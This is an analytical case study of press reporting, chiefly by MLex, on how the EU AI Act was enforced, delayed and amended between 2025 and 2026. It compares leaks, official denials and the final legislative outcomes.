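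The free text doesn't name the official or the companies, and the AI Office had an interest in putting pressure on companies before August. But readers can check part of the complaint, because the law requires providers to publish the summaries. A missing summary doesn't prove a breach, since companies generally have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out.

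On 26 August 2026, after the powers took effect, Masha Borak reported their first use in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). She wrote that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, asking about safety, security and how they trained their models. Her July forecast that the AI Office would start with safety and security was broadly right. She attributed the news to a Commission spokesman, which makes it easier to check than the March story because other journalists can ask the press office the same question.

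Other evidence supports her. Mätzler, who represents model providers, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and describes the AI Office's approach before then as "very cooperative". Virkkunen also confirmed the requests in an interview with Euractiv, summarised in Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*. She said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. She didn't name the recipients, and the five large developers that Euractiv asked had not replied before it published. The figure of more than 30 therefore depends on the Commission's own account.

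Regnier's tone had changed by 11 September, when reporters asked him about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. He said the AI Act was not "just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that in extreme cases the Commission could even recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents, including how many there had been and where they had affected the EU. Maximilian Henning reported this for Rapporteur, another news outlet, and Uuk passed it on in the EU AI Act Newsletter. The same issue carried an open letter from three campaign groups urging the EU to follow up the requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines.

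## Case: reporting on the delay of the AI Act, 2025 to 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, but the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. MLex reported that the Commission was considering a delay almost six months before the Commission proposed one. Between the report and the proposal, a Commission spokesman appeared to rule out a delay. These reports are a harder test than the stories on the code of practice, because many of them covered what officials might do rather than a nearly finished document.

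### The first report and the denial

On 26 May 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission eyes pausing AI Act's entry into application* that the Commission was considering postponing the law. He gave three reasons: the controversy over the code of practice, growing pushback from industry, and delays in the technical standards, which turn the law's general requirements into specifications companies can follow. The Commission might "stop the clock" on enforcement while legislators passed targeted amendments to simplify the law. Bertuzzi cautioned that the plan was "still to be confirmed" and described his sourcing only as "MLex has learned".

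Table.Briefings, a German news service for professionals, covered the same subject that day in *Commission on the AI Act* (2025), which its editors updated two days later. In it, a Commission spokesperson said on the record that the duties for general-purpose models would start in August as planned, and that "all options" were open for the coming package to simplify digital laws. This was firmer than anything in MLex's free text. But the article began by stating that the Commission "is stopping the clock on parts of the AI Act", which the Commission had not decided to do. This may be a translation error. MLex's wording was more careful and has held up better.

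On 28 May, Sifted's *EU could pause AI Act rollout amid industry backlash* (2025) credited MLex with the news and noted that the Commission had not replied to a request for comment. On 6 June, within 11 days of MLex's report, Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed its central claim. She told national ministers that if standards and guidelines were late, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act". PYMNTS's *Possible Delay in Implementing EU AI Act Now Formally on the Table* (2025) treated her words as confirming the rumours and referred back to MLex's report.

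On 4 July, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that "there is no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause. Foo (2025) reported for Reuters, in *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*, that he had specifically mentioned the August 2026 date for high-risk systems. IAPP took him to mean that the Commission was not considering a pause. That afternoon, MLex published *Decision to pause EU AI Act may come at next AI Board meeting* (Bertuzzi, 2025), which gave 18 September as a possible date for a decision on delaying parts of the law. The AI Board brings together the national authorities that apply the AI Act.

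Read literally, Regnier's statement and MLex's report were both right. Regnier was talking about the deadlines in the law, which nobody had changed or formally proposed to change by that day, and MLex had written only that officials were considering it. But Regnier gave a misleading impression of the Commission's thinking, because it had not ruled out a delay. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that Virkkunen had said the same week that she would settle the question by late August, and another spokesperson had told Euractiv that all options remained open for the simplification package.

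Kai Zenner, who runs the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, had given IAPP a simpler explanation in June, saying that the Commission was "heavily divided" and that its officials were telling the press different things. Regnier's "no grace period" statement may also be the denial that Bertuzzi wrote about on 22 July, after the Commission had privately offered a grace period to companies that signed the code.

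The May report was less accurate about the scope of the delay. Bertuzzi wrote about the AI Act as a whole and listed the dispute over the code first, so a model provider could have expected some relief, but the EU left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. In May the idea was to stop the clock first and amend the law afterwards, but the Commission eventually put the delay and the amendments into one proposal.

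### A decision that kept slipping

MLex's forecasts of when the Commission would decide were much worse than its forecasts for the code of practice. On 6 August, *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025) forecast a decision no earlier than September, which was correct but imprecise. On 29 August, Bertuzzi's (2025) headline was *Decision on EU AI Act postponement to come 'very, very soon'*.

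Five days later, *EU decision on pausing parts of AI Act pushed back by preparation delays* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the AI Board would meet on 24 October instead of 18 September, because an AI strategy for industry was late and governments were slow to set up their national authorities. On 7 October, *EU keeps buying time on AI Act's potential pause* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the decision was now expected in November, when the Commission was due to present its digital package. The decision came that month, as expected.

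The decision reported as coming "very, very soon" took 12 weeks. The quotation marks suggest that Bertuzzi was quoting someone else, and Virkkunen's own date of late August was also wrong, so most of the error was probably the Commission's. The Commission had nearly finished the code when MLex forecast its publication, but this was a political choice that officials could keep postponing. Subscribers at least heard about each postponement quickly, but a company that had scheduled its decision on compliance spending for late September would have had to wait two more months.

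### The leaked draft of November 2025

On the morning of 6 November, *Planned EU AI Act changes to include centralized enforcement, regulatory tweaks* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described an early draft of the AI omnibus that MLex had obtained. The draft would give the AI Office new oversight powers and extend exemptions to "small mid-cap" companies, which are slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized. It would also create a legal basis for processing sensitive data, soften registration duties and set a grace period for labelling AI-generated content. "LEAK: I got my hands on the digital omnibus on AI," Bertuzzi wrote on social media, adding that the draft dropped companies' obligation to ensure AI literacy. A few hours later he posted a second story from the same package, on the AI Office's plan to hire 53 more people.

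The Financial Times published its own story on the draft the next day, a Friday, according to Reuters' *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act* (2025). The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act after pressure* (2025) is a free syndicated copy, which makes the story easy to compare with MLex's. The Financial Times emphasised pressure from big technology companies and the US government, and quoted a senior EU official who said that the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the law. It also reported that the Commission was considering a one-year grace period for companies that broke the high-risk rules. The free part of MLex's article does not mention a delay to the high-risk rules, the change that mattered most to most companies.

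MLex reported on the draft a day before the Financial Times, but the Financial Times story was picked up more widely. Reuters based its report on that story, as did Nolan (2025) in *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* for Fortune. PYMNTS's *European Commission Considering Delaying Full Implementation of AI Act by a Year* (2025) took the delay to the high-risk rules from the Financial Times and the legal details from MLex. The Guardian credited MLex with reporting the planned changes first.

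Regnier spoke to reporters again that Friday, and his answer was very different from the one he gave in July. He said there was still no decision, but a "reflection" was under way, and the omnibus "would be the appropriate framework to address some of these concerns", according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025).

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November. A comparison of the leaked draft, the proposal and the law that Parliament and the Council adopted in June 2026 shows how far an accurate leak can be from the final rules. The law firm CMS's *LEAKED* (2025) summarises the draft, and *EU AI Act* (2025), by another law firm, Cooley, details the proposal. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the final labelling date.

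| Rule | Reports of the draft, early November 2025 | Proposal, 19 November 2025 | Law, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-readable labels, for generative AI already on the market | One-year grace period, fines from 2 August 2027 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in sensitive uses | One-year grace period under consideration | Six months after the Commission decides that standards are available, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
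| High-risk systems in regulated products | No separate date | 12 months after that decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

The time companies had to comply with the labelling rules shrank at every stage, and a company that had planned around the leaked date would have been eight months late. The delay to the high-risk rules grew, giving providers of systems in sensitive uses 16 extra months instead of the 12 that the Financial Times had reported.

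MLex's reporting was more reliable on the general direction of the changes. For instance, the final text kept the plan to centralise enforcement. The AI Office supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company provides both, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). National authorities remain responsible for some areas, including law enforcement, border management and financial institutions.

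### Governments' doubts and the fallback plan

The Commission proposed linking the delay for high-risk systems to the availability of standards and other support, as the law firm Slaughter and May explained in *AI Act changes*. So a company would know the latest date the rules could start, but not the actual date until the Commission made its decision. Bertuzzi raised this problem the same afternoon in a Comment, *EU AI Act delays and changes open door to a long string* (Bertuzzi, 2025), which listed "unclear deadlines" among the new uncertainties.

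National governments shared this worry. In *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act's key duties*, published on 3 December, Bertuzzi (2025) cited an internal document in which the governments warned that the approach lacked clear criteria and predictability and did not involve national authorities enough. Even supporters of a pause had concerns. Some governments asked what would happen if the standards were still not ready by the new dates, or if the amendments did not pass before August 2026.

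This was probably the most useful of MLex's reports on the omnibus. Parliament and the Council later dropped the conditional start and chose fixed dates. A Parliament spokesperson told Pinsent Masons, a law firm with its own news service, that they hoped this would increase clarity and predictability. Governments had asked for something very similar in the document. Readers of the December article could have seen which part of the proposal was weakest, five months before negotiators reached a deal.

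Later that month, MLex's *EU governments set to confirm AI Act 'high-risk' pause with minimal changes* predicted that governments would support the delay with "only minor tweaks". They did support it, and the Council's position of 13 March 2026 broadly followed the Commission's proposal, according to the legal publisher Conventus Law. Readers may disagree about whether the switch to fixed dates was a minor tweak. It kept the latest possible dates but removed the risk of an earlier start for companies.

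*EU AI Act delays could be separated out if proposed amendments get stuck* (Bertuzzi, 2025), published on 10 December, reported that the Commission was considering a separate law containing only the high-risk delay, as a fallback if the full package stalled. Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission officially remained committed to the full package. The fallback made sense because a dispute over another amendment could have kept the delay from being adopted before the old deadline. The legislators agreed in time and the Commission never needed the fallback, so the outcome is not evidence of how seriously officials had considered it. Companies could still learn from the article that someone in the Commission was preparing for the package to stall.

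### The breakdown of April 2026

The delay nearly failed to pass. Parliament had adopted its negotiating position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, and all three institutions agreed on the new dates for the high-risk rules by the time the trilogue opened on 28 April. But the talks collapsed that night over how the AI Act should apply to products that already have their own safety laws.

On 27 October 2025, before the Commission had published anything, Bertuzzi wrote on social media that it was weighing changes for such products, giving medical devices and industrial machinery as examples. In April he traced the breakdown to Parliament's push to move product laws from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, as IAPP reported. Makers of Section A products must meet the high-risk requirements directly. For Section B products, such as cars, the EU has to write similar requirements into the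 product's own law. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's negotiators, objected that moving everything would split the AI Act into "twelve separate compliance logics".

MLex had a full field of competitors that night, which makes it a good occasion for comparing them.

| Outlet | What its reporters added |
| --- | --- |
| MLex | The legal change in dispute, the time of the breakdown and an expected new meeting in around two weeks |
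| POLITICO | The political line-up: Parliament's centre-right, with German backing, against several governments and the centre-left |
| Euractiv | The split inside Germany's coalition, including a letter from Social Democrats urging their MEPs to oppose any weakening |
| Reuters | A Cypriot official, speaking for the Council's presidency, who confirmed that the talks had failed, and a new round in two weeks |

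MLex would have been most useful to a company lawyer, while POLITICO or Euractiv would have been more useful to a lobbyist deciding whom to call. According to the Future of Life Institute, Pieter Haeck of POLITICO reported that the negotiators had set no date to resume. Bertuzzi of MLex and Reuters expected another meeting in about two weeks. Both reports can be true, since people may expect a meeting before its date is set. The two-week estimate gave readers more to plan with, though the deal came sooner, after eight days.

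Negotiators reached the deal at 4:30 am on 7 May, according to Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*. By 06:05 GMT, Newman had reported the main points on MLex: a ban on AI-generated intimate content, the high-risk delay and changes for products with their own safety laws. The two sides compromised on the last point by exempting machinery from direct application of the AI Act and creating a way to limit the Act for other products, such as toys and medical devices, where a product law has similar requirements.

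Parliament approved the amendments in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. The Council approved them on 29 June, less than five weeks before the original deadline for high-risk systems. The law firm Morgan Lewis advised businesses to treat the changes mainly as extra time to comply, because most of the obligations remained.

### Reading the wording, and why officials leak

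MLex's wording about its sources was a rough guide to how far readers could rely on each report. When it had "obtained" a draft or cited an internal document, its claims were specific and readers could later check them. In the reports of May, September, October and 10 December, it used "MLex has learned" to introduce officials' intentions and timetables. The source behind that phrase could be anything from a document to a single conversation, and the timetables changed most.

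A report that the Commission "is considering" a delay remains true even if the delay never happens, so MLex's good record on such claims is less impressive than it looks. MLex also did well on claims that could have been proved wrong, such as the contents of the November draft and the governments' objections in December, which are better tests of its reporting.

Officials sometimes leak a plan to see how people react before they commit to it, and the May report would fit that pattern. Within two weeks, the Commission knew that Czechia wanted a two-year delay, Germany was open to an extension and Spain was wary of deregulation, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But the Commission would also have learned this if Bertuzzi had simply heard about a real discussion. If Zenner was right about rival camps, an opponent of the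 pause could also have leaked the plan, hoping that a public outcry would kill it.

The November leak is even easier to explain without assuming a strategy. The Financial Times reported that the Commission was still discussing the draft internally and with national governments, so many people could have passed it on. Since MLex doesn't name its sources, it is safest to assume that somebody wanted a story out, even though readers can't tell who.

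Leaks like these can have effects of their own. Virkkunen complained in June 2025 that the discussion about a delay had already "created much uncertainty" and made companies less willing to engage with the process. Bertuzzi wrote in August that the limbo had given opponents of the rules room to lobby for changes. Some of those companies were presumably MLex subscribers, for whom an early report of an undecided plan was valuable because they still had time to influence it.
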